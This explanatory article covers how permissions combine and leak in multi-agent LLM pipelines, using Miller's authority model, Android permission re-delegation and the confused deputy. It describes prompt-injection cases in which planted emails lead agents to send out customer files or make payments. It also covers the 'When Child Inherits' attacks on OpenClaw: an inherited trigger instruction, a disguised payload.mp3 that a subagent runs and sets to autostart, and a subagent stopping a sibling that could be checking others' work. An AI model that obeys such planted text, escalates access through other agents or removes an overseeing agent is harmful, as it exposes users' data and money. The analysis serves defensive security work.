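# How permissions combine and leak in multi-agent AI pipelines

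## What can an agent do alone, and what can it do through others?

In a multi-agent AI pipeline, several AI agents divide a task and pass their results to one another. Developers use these pipelines for research, programming and customer support, and a single pipeline may have access to private records, the open web and an outgoing mail server. Access rules often apply to each agent separately, so one may read the database and another may send email. But because the agents send each other data and requests, the pipeline as a whole can do things that no single agent had permission to do. Android phones posed a similar problem earlier, because Android apps also have separate permissions and exchange messages. Security researchers have worked on the Android problem for about fifteen years.

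### Agents, tools and messages

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run for it, such as fetching a web page, querying a database, or sending an email. The model writes a request for a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces its next output. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by engineers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

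Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, treat one step of the loop as a function. In simplified notation:

$$f_a(c, I) = (O, r)$$

Here $c$ is the context of agent $a$, and $I$ is the set of inputs at that step, which may be user queries, tool results or passages from a document database. The agent outputs a set of invocations, $O$, and a natural-language reply, $r$. An invocation is either a tool call or a message to another agent. A round starts with a user's query and ends when no agent issues a further invocation. Because one agent's message can lead another agent to call a tool, a list of an agent's own tool calls leaves out part of what it can bring about.

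In *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, hands parts of it to subagents and combines what they return. Each subagent has its own context and ends once it has delivered its result. If one subagent finds something that another needs, the orchestrator has to pass it on. On an internal research test in 2025, Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, although multi-agent systems typically processed about fifteen times as much text as ordinary chats. Other designs let agents publish messages on a shared bus, or read and write the same files. Any route by which one agent's output reaches another is a channel, even if the designer didn't think of it as a message.

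In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This is possible because instructions and material for analysis arrive in the same context. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls the attack direct when the attacker types into the chat field and indirect when the instructions are in a web page, document or email. Anyone who knows the address of an agent that reads email can attempt an indirect attack.

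Developers can train models to give trusted instructions more weight, or mark untrusted text with special symbols. The studies surveyed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) show that the risk can be partly reduced, but they don't provide a general solution. Nasr and colleagues, cited in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. When analysing what a pipeline can do, it is prudent to assume that whoever controls the text an agent reads may also control its next action.

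### Permission and authority

Computer scientists distinguished direct from indirect power long before they applied the idea to AI agents. In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may be hostile to one another, Miller (2006) separates permission from authority. A program has permission for an action if the access rules let it perform that action directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

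Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix system file `/etc/passwd`. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but Bob has permission to talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, with Alice as a proxy, and neither program has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends on both how permissions are arranged and how Alice behaves. If Alice were reprogrammed to refuse, Bob would lose that authority even though no permission had changed. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses a version about reading, in which Bob may not open the file but Alice sends Bob copies of the text.

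An agent's effective capability set is everything it can cause or learn, through its own permissions or through other agents. This is close to what Miller calls authority, but somewhat wider. Miller analyzes how access rights leak, and leaves out information leaks and covert channels, which are routes that the system's rules never provided for. The effective capability set has to include information because a pipeline that discloses a customer's file has failed even if no agent gained a new right.

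Some recent writing on agents uses "authority" in a different sense from Miller's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses it for the scope of resources and effects open to a user, agent or service, part of which a user can delegate to an agent for a task. This is close to the everyday meaning, what someone has allowed. Miller uses the word for what can actually happen, and a leak is a case where that differs from what was allowed.

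Looking up a permission is easy, while working out authority is not. Suppose a policy must never let Bob reach a third program, Carol. A check of current permissions is trivial and unsafe, since Bob may reach Carol through somebody else. An exact calculation of Bob's eventual authority is intractable, because it depends on what the programs along the way will do. Miller therefore works with larger sets that are certain to contain the true one:

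$$EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA$$

$EA$ is eventual authority. $TA$, the topological bound on it, uses only the map of which program has access to which and assumes that every program is hostile. $BA$, the behavioural bound, also uses knowledge of how some of the programs behave. If Bob's access to Carol is absent from either bound, Bob cannot obtain it. The topological bound is easy to compute (it is a closure, the set that results from applying rules until nothing new appears), but it flags many harmless arrangements as unsafe. The behavioural bound flags fewer, provided the knowledge of behaviour is correct. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined these notions in a small programming calculus.

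"Capability" also has two senses. In "effective capability set" it means an ability. In the object-capability literature, which includes Miller's thesis, it means an unforgeable reference, held by a program, that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the program `cp`, which has to run with the user's access to all files because the names could refer to any of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files first and gives `cat` a connection to each. `cat` needs only those two connections, although on ordinary systems it still runs with the user's full access. A capability token is a credential that names a permitted action and gives its holder the right to perform it. An agent holding a token for one customer's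 record could read that record without access to the whole database.

### Four agents and their permissions

For example, a company might use four agents to answer customers' questions. One of them, the Orchestrator, exchanges messages with the other three, which cannot message each other directly.

| Agent | What it may do directly | Exchanges messages with |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Send and receive messages inside the pipeline | Reader, Records agent, Mailer |
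| Reader | Read the web and inbound mail | Orchestrator |
| Records agent | Read the customer database | Orchestrator |
| Mailer | Send external email | Orchestrator |

The effective capability set of each of the four agents depends both on permissions and on what each agent does with the messages it receives. An administrator who checks the agents' permissions one at a time will correctly find a sensible division of labour. The agent that reads strangers' text has no permission to access the database, and the agent with database access has no permission to send mail.

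### The Android model

Android separates its apps more strictly than most desktop systems separate programs. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, each app gets its own Linux user ID and runs in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart. By default, an app in this sandbox cannot read another app's data or dial the phone.

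An app that needs more access must declare it in its manifest, a file in the app package that lists the app's parts and the permissions it requires. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* distinguishes restricted data, such as the user's contacts, from restricted actions, such as recording audio. The system grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation, but the app must ask the user for riskier ones while it is running. Before Android 6.0, users made that choice at installation, according to Wang and Wu's *Android Inter-App Communication* (2018).

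Android apps are built from four types of component, according to Android Developers' *Application fundamentals*. An activity is a screen the user sees, a service works in the background, a broadcast receiver reacts to announcements such as a low battery, and a content provider manages data that other apps may query. Any app can ask the system to start another app's component if the other app allows it. For instance, an app that needs a photo can start the camera app's capture screen and receive the picture, with no camera code of its own. The capture screen runs in the camera app's process. In Miller's terms, the first app has gained some authority through a proxy, as everyone involved intends.

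The request travels as an Android intent, a message object with which one component addresses another. An explicit Android intent names the component that should receive it. An implicit one names only an action, such as showing a place on a map, and leaves the system to find a recipient. For this purpose apps publish filters in their manifests. Android Developers describe how the system compares the action, the type of data and the category of an implicit Android intent with each filter, and delivers it only where all three match. If several screens qualify, the user chooses. (The documentation says that such a filter declares a component's "capabilities", in the sense of abilities.)

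Bhandari, Ben Jaballah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* that apps need no special permission to send these messages, and that Android does not require apps to tell the user about them. A developer can protect a receiving component by closing it to other apps or by requiring callers to hold a particular permission. Apps can also pass data through content providers and shared storage. The sandbox therefore limits what each app does directly but leaves much of what apps do for one another unrestricted. A privileged app may carry out a request it should have refused, which makes it a confused deputy, or two apps may pool their permissions, which is collusion.

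### From apps to agents

Ji and colleagues relate these two Android problems to multi-agent systems and apply the term "confused deputy" to agents that act on other agents' messages. They also cite AIOS, an agent platform that treats agents as apps and the language model as the operating system. The Android and multi-agent cases are similar enough to compare row by row.

| Android | Agent pipeline | What the two have in common |
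|---|---|---|
| App | Agent | Holds its own permissions |
| Android intent | Message between agents | Carries a request or data to a recipient |
| Manifest | Tool list | States what the holder may ask to use directly |
| Installation | Spawning (creating a subagent) | Adds a participant to the system |

Each row is a hypothesis. Researchers can reuse methods that took years to develop on phones if it holds, but those methods may give false assurance if it doesn't. Three properties of agents could make a hypothesis fail.

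Messages between agents are usually prose, which the receiving agent has to interpret. An Android intent, by contrast, has fixed fields that the system matches mechanically, and the receiving app's code determines what happens next. When Anthropic's lead agent told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The subagents misread the instruction without any attacker being involved. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional distributed systems fix in code which part calls which, whereas agent workflows settle this at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside observations.

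An orchestrator also creates subagents in the middle of a task, deciding how many to create and what to tell them. Early versions of Anthropic's system spawned 50 subagents for simple queries. A topological bound starts from a map of the participants, and part of that map may not exist until the pipeline is running, whereas an analyst can study an Android app's manifest and code before anyone installs it. Miller's model allows for new participants because a new object can reach only what its creator supplies or what later messages introduce, so access spreads only along existing connections. Whether a new subagent is restricted in the same way depends on the software that creates it.

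Finally, agents' behaviour varies between runs. Anthropic found this even with identical prompts, and small changes to its lead agent changed what the subagents did in ways the engineers could not predict. If the Mailer refuses a suspicious request in a test, it may still comply with the same request the next day. This weakens the behavioural bound, which depends on knowing what a program will do. The topological bound is unaffected because it already allows for the worst behaviour by every participant, but an administrator who relies on it alone will have to forbid many pipelines that would have done no harm.

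## What permissions does a subagent receive when it is created?

When an orchestrator creates a subagent, the framework (the software that runs the agents) must give it a set of permissions. Four basic rules are possible. In the table, $P(a)$ is the parent's permissions, $P(b)$ is the child's, $R$ is the set a developer configured for the child's role, and $S$ is a set the parent names when it creates the child. The table shows which permissions each rule gives the Reader from the customer-service pipeline, first with the Orchestrator's current permissions and then with an Orchestrator that holds every permission in the pipeline.

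| Rule | Child's permissions | Reader, if the Orchestrator can only exchange messages | Reader, if the Orchestrator holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | $P(b) = P(a)$ | Messages | Everything |
| Configured set | $P(b) = R$ | Messages, web, inbound mail | Messages, web, inbound mail |
| Intersection | $P(b) = R \cap P(a)$ | Messages | Messages, web, inbound mail |
| Named subset | $P(b) = S$, where $S \subseteq P(a)$ | At most messages | Whatever the Orchestrator names |

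An Orchestrator that can only exchange messages has no web access to pass on, so it can create a working Reader only if the framework uses configured sets. Under any other rule, an administrator has to give the Orchestrator access to the web, the customer database and outgoing mail before it can pass them to subagents. An attacker whose injected instruction reached the Orchestrator could then use all three directly.

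In return, the other rules guarantee that $P(b) \subseteq P(a)$. Because this holds at every step down a chain of descendants, no agent holds a permission that the first one lacked. Configured sets give no such guarantee. Suppose the Reader may create subagents, and a planted email instructs it to create a Records agent to fetch a customer's file and a Mailer to send the file out. Both actions happen, although the Reader has permission to do neither itself. The right to create agents therefore effectively gives its holder the permissions of every role it can create, and an analyst should count those permissions in the holder's effective capability set. Under intersection, the Reader's children could at most read the web and inbound mail.

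Copying the Orchestrator's permissions to the Reader creates a simpler problem. If the Orchestrator has every permission, so does the Reader, and a single malicious email can cause the Reader to empty the database without involving another agent.

Named subsets can be much narrower than roles. For example, an Orchestrator with database access could give a Records agent access to one customer's record for one task. But the Orchestrator is a language model that picks the subset based on text an attacker may have influenced. The rule limits what the Orchestrator can grant, but it can still choose badly within that limit.

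### What current frameworks pass on

A new agent receives tools, credentials, files and conversation history separately, and a framework may apply a different rule to each. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the defaults of Claude Code, a coding agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, documents its rules mainly in *Sub-agent tool policy* and *Sub-agent tool reference*. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit, lets one agent hand a conversation to another.

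| New or receiving agent | Tools by default | Conversation history by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | The main conversation's tools, less a fixed list | None; the parent writes a task message |
| Claude Code fork | Exactly the parent's tools | All of it |
| OpenClaw subagent | Its own policy within the parent's limits, less a fixed list | None |
| OpenClaw subagent tied to a chat thread | The same | All of it |
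| Agent receiving an OpenAI handoff | Its own configured tools | All of it |

Claude Code starts a subagent with a copy of its parent's tools. If the developer lists tools for the subagent's role, the subagent gets the intersection of that list and the parent's tools. Tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, can be an exception. A developer can attach such a server to a subagent alone, which gives it tools the parent lacks. Anthropic suggests this to keep tool descriptions from filling the parent's context, but it also means the developer sets that part of the subagent's permissions independently of the parent's. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores this setting in subagents that come with a plugin.

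A tool list is also a coarse description of what an agent may do. One of Anthropic's example subagents inherits every tool except those for writing and editing files, but it keeps Bash, which runs shell commands that can also write files. Whether the subagent can write files this way depends on the permission mode, the setting for which actions need the user's approval. A subagent with no mode of its own inherits the main conversation's. If the main conversation's mode skips approval prompts, the subagent skips them too, even if its developer specified a stricter mode. Approvals can also spread from a subagent to the main conversation, because when a user grants a background subagent permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session.

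OpenClaw is stricter about tools. According to its documentation, every restrictive layer of its policy must allow a tool, and a denial always overrides permission. This creates the same difficulty as with the Orchestrator that can only exchange messages, so OpenClaw has a setting that allows exceptions. In the documented example, an intake agent that may not run commands or edit files hands programming work to a coding agent that may. A human operator has to name the coding agent in the configuration, and the coding agent can't transfer the exception to a third agent. Without the exception, the caller's limits apply.

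OpenClaw narrows a subagent's tools by intersection but widens its credentials by union. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that a subagent first loads the credentials of the agent it runs as, and that OpenClaw then adds the shared credentials as a fallback. No setting isolates an agent from the shared credentials. An administrator who looks only at a subagent's tools would therefore think it more confined than it is.

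According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, persistent sessions that appear in the user's sidebar are exempt from the fixed list of denials, so they can send messages, unlike ordinary helpers. Inherited and configured restrictions still apply to them.

A subagent can receive instructions through files. A Claude Code subagent starts in the main conversation's working directory, and most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files. An OpenClaw subagent gets startup files from the workspace of the agent it runs as. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw adds two of these files, `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md`, to the agent's prompt at every turn. An agent with permission to edit these files can change later agents' instructions without sending those agents a message.

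In the Agents SDK, developers define which tools each agent has. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to create a separate specialist agent only when the next stage needs different instructions, tools or policy. The specialist sees the entire conversation unless the developer adds a filter, so giving two agents different tools does not by default limit the information they share.

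Isolating subagents is practical. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that gives each subagent its own workspace, a fresh context and a list of tools allowed for its role. It compares broad roles with six specialist ones, four of them read-only. The specialists scored best among the three practical designs on an index of delegation quality, success, speed and cost. The results give no sign that narrow roles make delegation worse, though the test did not measure security and the specialists differed in more than their tools.

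### How a compromised parent affects its children

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already taken control of one agent through prompt injection or a similar method. It examines how far the damage spreads when agents create other agents.

Cai and colleagues model the agents as a tree. Every agent except the root, $a_0$, has exactly one parent, and $E$ is the set of parent–child pairs. An agent $b$ has a role $\rho(b)$, a memory $m(b)$, and a set $\kappa(b)$ of "capabilities", which are operations such as creating, terminating or messaging other agents. The function $\tau$ maps each role to the tools and services it may use. At creation, a child inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. A child can be session-based, keeping up a conversation over many turns, or task-oriented, doing one piece of work and returning the result.

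A correct implementation has to preserve three invariants. The first concerns termination:

$$\text{Terminate}(a,b) \Rightarrow \text{kill} \in \kappa(a) \,\wedge\, \big((a,b) \in E \,\vee\, a = a_0\big)$$

Only an agent's parent or the root may stop it, and only if it holds the operation "kill". The second invariant limits the child's memory according to the chosen mode:

$$m(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} m(a) & \text{if the child inherits everything} \\ \sigma(a,b) & \text{if it inherits a part} \\ \emptyset & \text{if it inherits nothing} \end{cases}$$

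Here $\sigma(a,b)$ is the part of the parent's memory that it selected. The third invariant is $\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b))$, so a child may use only the resources of its role. This applies the configured-set rule as an upper limit. The invariant doesn't depend on the parent's permissions, so a parent with few permissions could create a child with more without violating it.

Cai and colleagues identified four classes of vulnerability and built an attack for each on OpenClaw version 3.13. They ran OpenClaw in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but turned on command-line access.

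To test **unrestricted memory inheritance**, researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, and changed the file. When someone wrote "popcorn" to the subagent, it read out the new contents. The subagent had therefore inherited the instruction itself, since a copy of the main agent's earlier answer would have contained the old text.

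The test of **missing resource access control** used a malicious program disguised as `payload.mp3`. A subagent whose initial prompt had nothing to do with running commands made the file executable, ran it, and registered it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw did not block or query any of these steps. The disguise was meant to get past the model vendor's guardrails, so the model provided some protection.

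In a test of **unauthorized sibling termination**, the main agent created one subagent to report the Bitcoin price every half hour and another to update the price every ten seconds. The researchers told the first subagent to stop the second, and it did, although it was not the second's parent. An attacker could use this to remove an agent that was checking the others' work.

The remaining class, **asynchronous memory divergence**, arises because parent and child do not share updates after the child is created. In the test, the main agent read a file containing "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a subagent overwrote the contents with "COMPROMISED", but the main agent's record did not change. This is a real fault, but programs without inherited memory can also have such conflicts over a shared file. Cai and colleagues also argue that a child keeps a malicious instruction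 after someone deletes it from the parent. That follows from their model, but this test did not demonstrate it.

They tried five further models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five reproduced the core behaviours. They report no success rates, so it isn't clear how often each attack works. The consistency still supports their view that the faults lie mostly in the framework. They compared two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, by examining their designs, without running the attacks on them.

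| Vulnerability | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Demonstrated | Limited to what the parent includes in the child's starting prompt |
| Missing resource access control | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit; Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands |
| Asynchronous memory divergence | Demonstrated for a shared file | Present by design |
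| Unauthorized sibling termination | Demonstrated | Absent, because neither has session-based subagents |

Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mainly to features the two systems lack. Subagents in both systems inherit little, but only by a convention that no policy enforces, so a later version could easily introduce the same faults.

OpenClaw's documentation says ordinary subagents are isolated by default, and an older copy posted by OpenClawBot lists isolation as a goal. Cai and colleagues write, however, that in practice a subagent receives its parent's complete state, including the chat history. The popcorn test shows only that an instruction passed from parent to child, not how. It may have passed through the chat transcript, since the researchers worked through a Discord server and OpenClaw's current rules give the transcript to a subagent tied to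 a chat thread. The main agent might also have saved the instruction in a workspace file that OpenClaw loads into the child's prompt, and blocking either route would leave the other open.

### Why inherited memory acts like a permission

Suppose the Records agent has looked up a customer and returned the file to the Orchestrator. If the Orchestrator then creates the Mailer with a copy of the conversation, the Mailer has the customer's file even though it has no permission to read the database. For this file, inheriting the conversation has the same effect as being granted read access.

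Passwords and access keys are worse, because the child may be able to use them to gain more access. OpenClaw's tool reference warns that forked subagents that run on OpenAI's Codex receive earlier tool output with secrets unmasked. If a tool once printed an access key, the child receives it, and a child with a shell or a network connection could then use the key to reach a service that isn't in its tool list.

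The joke-teller already had permission to read files, but the rule it inherited affected when it used that permission. Copied memory can therefore change both permissions and behaviour, the two things authority depends on in Miller's account. Anyone applying Miller's model to agents has to count text among the things a creator supplies.

If every new agent gets a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction planted in the root agent reaches every descendant. Cai and colleagues derive this as a corollary and treat it as the worst case, since a task-oriented child with a short, specific prompt may never receive the planted instruction. Claude Code's ordinary subagents have the same partial protection, but its forks do not, and in recent versions Claude can start a fork without the user asking for one. Even a fresh context isn't a complete defence, because a compromised parent can put the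 instruction in the task message it writes.

The copy also has a date. If a child receives its parent's memory at time $t_0$, then

$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0}$$

and later changes to $m(a)$ do not reach it. A user might tell the Orchestrator to send a customer's file to a certain address, and correct the address a minute later. A Mailer created in between still has the old one. The same applies if somebody finds a planted instruction and deletes it from the Orchestrator's context. Deleting it there does not tell the framework which children have copies.

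Such a copy may last a long time. Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default, and a resumed subagent gets its whole history back. The parent can send the subagent a correction, but only if the parent detects that one is needed.

Frameworks sometimes store a snapshot of permissions too. OpenClaw records which tools the requester was allowed to use. If an administrator later changes that person's tool rules, an existing child keeps the old ones when it runs on its own or when an authenticated operator resumes it. Current global, agent and sandbox restrictions still apply. If the administrator tightened the rules, the child keeps a permission that the requester has lost. Loosening them is harmless, because the child only lacks a permission it could have had.

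### The proposed capability registry

Cai and colleagues propose three mechanisms against these faults. The main one is the Agent Capability Registry, a central list of what each agent may do. At creation, the parent registers the child's permitted operations $\kappa(b)$ and its permitted resources:

$$\phi(b) = \tau(\rho(b))$$

Neither set can change afterwards. An enforcement point intercepts every tool call and every operation on another agent, and allows only those in the appropriate set. In the `payload.mp3` attack, the subagent's role would not include a shell, so the registry would refuse the first command regardless of what the model had read. Permission to terminate applies to a specific agent, and a subagent can hold it only for its own children. A parent also cannot grant any permission that it does not hold itself.

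That last rule adds the comparison with the parent that the third invariant lacks. It also brings back an earlier problem, because an Orchestrator that can only exchange messages could not register the Reader, the Records agent or the Mailer. A company that adopted the registry would have to widen the Orchestrator's permissions or make a controlled exception, as OpenClaw does for its coding agents.

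Cai and colleagues state as a theorem, without proof, that agents under the registry stay within their registered sets. This can hold only if every relevant action passes through the enforcement point, which is difficult to ensure in practice. They concede that checking for explicit termination commands would not be enough, because the Bitcoin reporter stopped its sibling through its own reasoning. They propose that the framework suspend any such termination until the common parent confirms it. The registry's permissions are also only as precise as its role definitions. A programming subagent may need a shell for its work, and a registry that lists only "shell" would let it run the malicious file.

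The second mechanism divides the parent's memory into segments, labels each by sensitivity, and gives a child only the segments its role permits. It depends on accurate labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. Sensitivity labels protect secrets, but a planted instruction often arrives in material that isn't secret, such as a web page. If the framework labels that page as public, every child may inherit it. Keeping hostile instructions out would require a second label for how trustworthy each segment's source is.

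Cai and colleagues propose an append-only log, which the parent writes to, to deal with stale memory. When the parent withdraws a segment, it records the withdrawal, and children check the log before acting on anything they inherited. A child's model may handle this check badly, so Cai and colleagues prefer that the framework itself reject outdated actions. The log can help only after somebody has noticed the problem.

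They demonstrated the attacks but only proposed the defences, with arguments for how each would have stopped its attack. They report no implementation, so the registry's overhead and the number of legitimate actions it would block are unknown.

### How far the comparison with Android holds

An Android app declares its permissions in its manifest before installation, and no app creates another app and chooses that app's permissions. One app can start a component of another, but that component already exists and runs with the permissions of the app it belongs to. If an app starts another of its own processes, that process normally runs under the same Linux user ID and so has the same access, as in the copy rule, but within a single app.

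Configured sets are the closest to the way phone apps receive permissions. A developer lists the role's tools in advance, as an app developer writes a manifest, and an analyst can read the list before the pipeline runs. But a phone's user decides to install an app, usually once, whereas an orchestrator decides when to create subagents and may create dozens during a task, based on text that a stranger could have written.

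With copying, intersection or named subsets, a subagent's permissions depend on its tool list, which agent created it, and what permissions that agent held at the time. Two subagents with the same role can therefore have different permissions. Methods that start from a fixed manifest for each app need changes to work on such systems.

Inherited memory has no close counterpart in the Android model, because a newly installed app does not begin with another app's private data or half-finished instructions. The nearest precedent is the older Unix fork operation, which creates a process with a copy of its parent's memory and access to the parent's open files. Claude Code and OpenClaw also use the word "fork" for subagents that start with the parent's conversation. To reuse a method developed for phones, an analyst would have to add the roles that each agent can create and the text with which each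 new agent starts, since an Android manifest has no field for either.

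## How can an agent with few permissions act through one with more?

In the customer-service pipeline, the Reader cannot send email. But if it tells the Orchestrator that a customer is waiting for a certain message, the Orchestrator may pass the request to the Mailer, which may send the message. A stranger who writes to the company can thus send mail from the company's own address. This makes the Mailer a confused deputy, a component that uses its own permissions for a requester who lacks them. The term comes from a 1970s accident involving a billing file.

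### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to keep statistics in a SYSX file on which language features people used, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

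The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The permission check worked as designed, since the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX. Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name itself. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when the staff gave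 the compiler permission to write to SYSX for a different purpose.

Hardy argues that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not tell the operating system which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of permissions, and the call did not cover permissions for things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references. The compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a reference for writing to it, even if they knew the file's name.

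### Permission re-delegation on Android

On a phone, the deputy is an app with a permission that the user granted, and the requester is another app without it. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues use the term "permission re-delegation" for cases where the first app performs a privileged operation for the second without involving the user. For example, an app that isn't allowed to send text messages could get one sent by calling a public notification function in an app that is.

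The researchers examined 872 apps: the 16 system apps in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in the Android Market, and the 100 most popular paid ones. They read each app's manifest to find its permissions and any services or broadcast receivers that any other app could start. They focused on these two component types because both can run in the background, where the user may not notice them. They counted an app as at risk if it had both a notable permission and an unprotected component of either type. In total, 320 apps (37%) met both conditions, including 11 of the 16 system apps.

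An app at risk may still be safe if its public component never uses the permission, or if its code checks who is calling, which a manifest does not show. Felt and colleagues looked for such checks in 50 random apps with public components and found only one app that used a check to protect a service or receiver.

The researchers then searched the at-risk system apps for actual vulnerabilities. Their tool took each app's code apart and built a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Any path from a public entry point to a restricted operation was a possible vulnerability, and the researchers wrote a test program to check whether the path could be exploited. They built attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 system apps, and all of the attacks ran with no visible sign to the user.

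When a user pressed certain buttons in the Settings app, the app's screen sent a message to its own broadcast receiver, which switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. The receiver accepted the same message from any other app. In the Desk Clock app, an unprivileged app could request an alarm with no end time, and the phone would ring, vibrate and stay awake until the user killed the process.

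The 15 vulnerabilities are a minimum, because the tool missed some kinds of function calls and Android's documentation of permissions was incomplete. The researchers looked for working attacks only in system apps, so the study does not show how many of the other 309 at-risk apps were exploitable. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

### A formal condition for agents

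Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the agent version with a permission graph. Its nodes are users, agents, tools and data, and $R$ is the set of permitted connections. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

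A user who lacks permission to access a target can reach it through an agent that has permission. In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

Read literally, these conditions also cover desirable behaviour. Tymshare's users could not write to the statistics file, but the compiler could, and it did so whenever a user ran it. The same difficulty arises at every step of the customer-service pipeline. For example, the Orchestrator has no permission to send mail, so even its legitimate requests to the Mailer come from an agent without that permission. The bad cases differ in whose instruction caused the access and whether that person was entitled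 to the result.

Siu and colleagues describe the failure as carrying out an action that its "commanding source" is not permitted to perform. They define a function $I$ that returns the inputs that served as instructions for a given action. A programmer could work out $I$ for Hardy's compiler by reading the code, since one line wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output. For a language model, Siu and colleagues treat $I$ as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, so nobody can yet check their formal condition exactly, even though it is precisely defined.

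Writers also disagree about who the requester is in a "confused deputy" problem. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for a logged-in user who asks for too much, and classify a planted instruction in an email as indirect prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to injected content, where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In both cases, a component uses its permissions for somebody who lacks them. The two often occur together in a pipeline, because the author of an email can reach the Mailer only through agents whose requests the Mailer normally carries out.

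### Where a read-only task becomes a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) follows a request through an invented six-step example. A user asks for a summary of some invoices, which requires only permission to read them.

| Step | What happens | Limit on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize invoices in an inbox | Read only |
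| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text | Read only |
| 3 | The text asks for a side effect, such as a payment | Read only |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without the read-only limit | **Lost here** |
| 5 | The downstream tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request | None |
| 6 | The receiving service verifies the caller, but cannot determine that an email caused the request | None |

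In this example, the orchestrator treats the email's text as an instruction, which is a failure of the model. It then sends the finance subagent a request without the user's limit, and the surrounding software does not prevent this. If the request had included the limit and the payment tool had enforced it, the payment would have failed even though the orchestrator had followed the email's instruction.

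The finance subagent may have done nothing unusual, since its job is to make payments on request and the request came from the orchestrator. Taking payment tools away from the orchestrator would not have prevented the payment, because the orchestrator never used such a tool.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines $P$ as the set of actions the platform permits an agent to take, and $D \subseteq P$ as the set its current assignment covers. An agent violates its delegated scope when it takes an action in $P \setminus D$ that changes something. Organizations usually grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments may change every hour. In the invoice example, the payment is in $P$ for the finance subagent but not in $D$, because it falls outside the task the user delegated.

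### Attacks on multi-agent systems

Ji and colleagues built a working example in a simulated smart home. They used AIOS and AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent conversations, with each agent's messages going to all the others. The user installs a third-party web browser app that includes a search agent with access to Google. Another agent controls the door lock. The search agent has hidden instructions to get the door unlocked before every search. When the user next looks something up, the search agent broadcasts a request for help with the front door, and the lock agent opens it.

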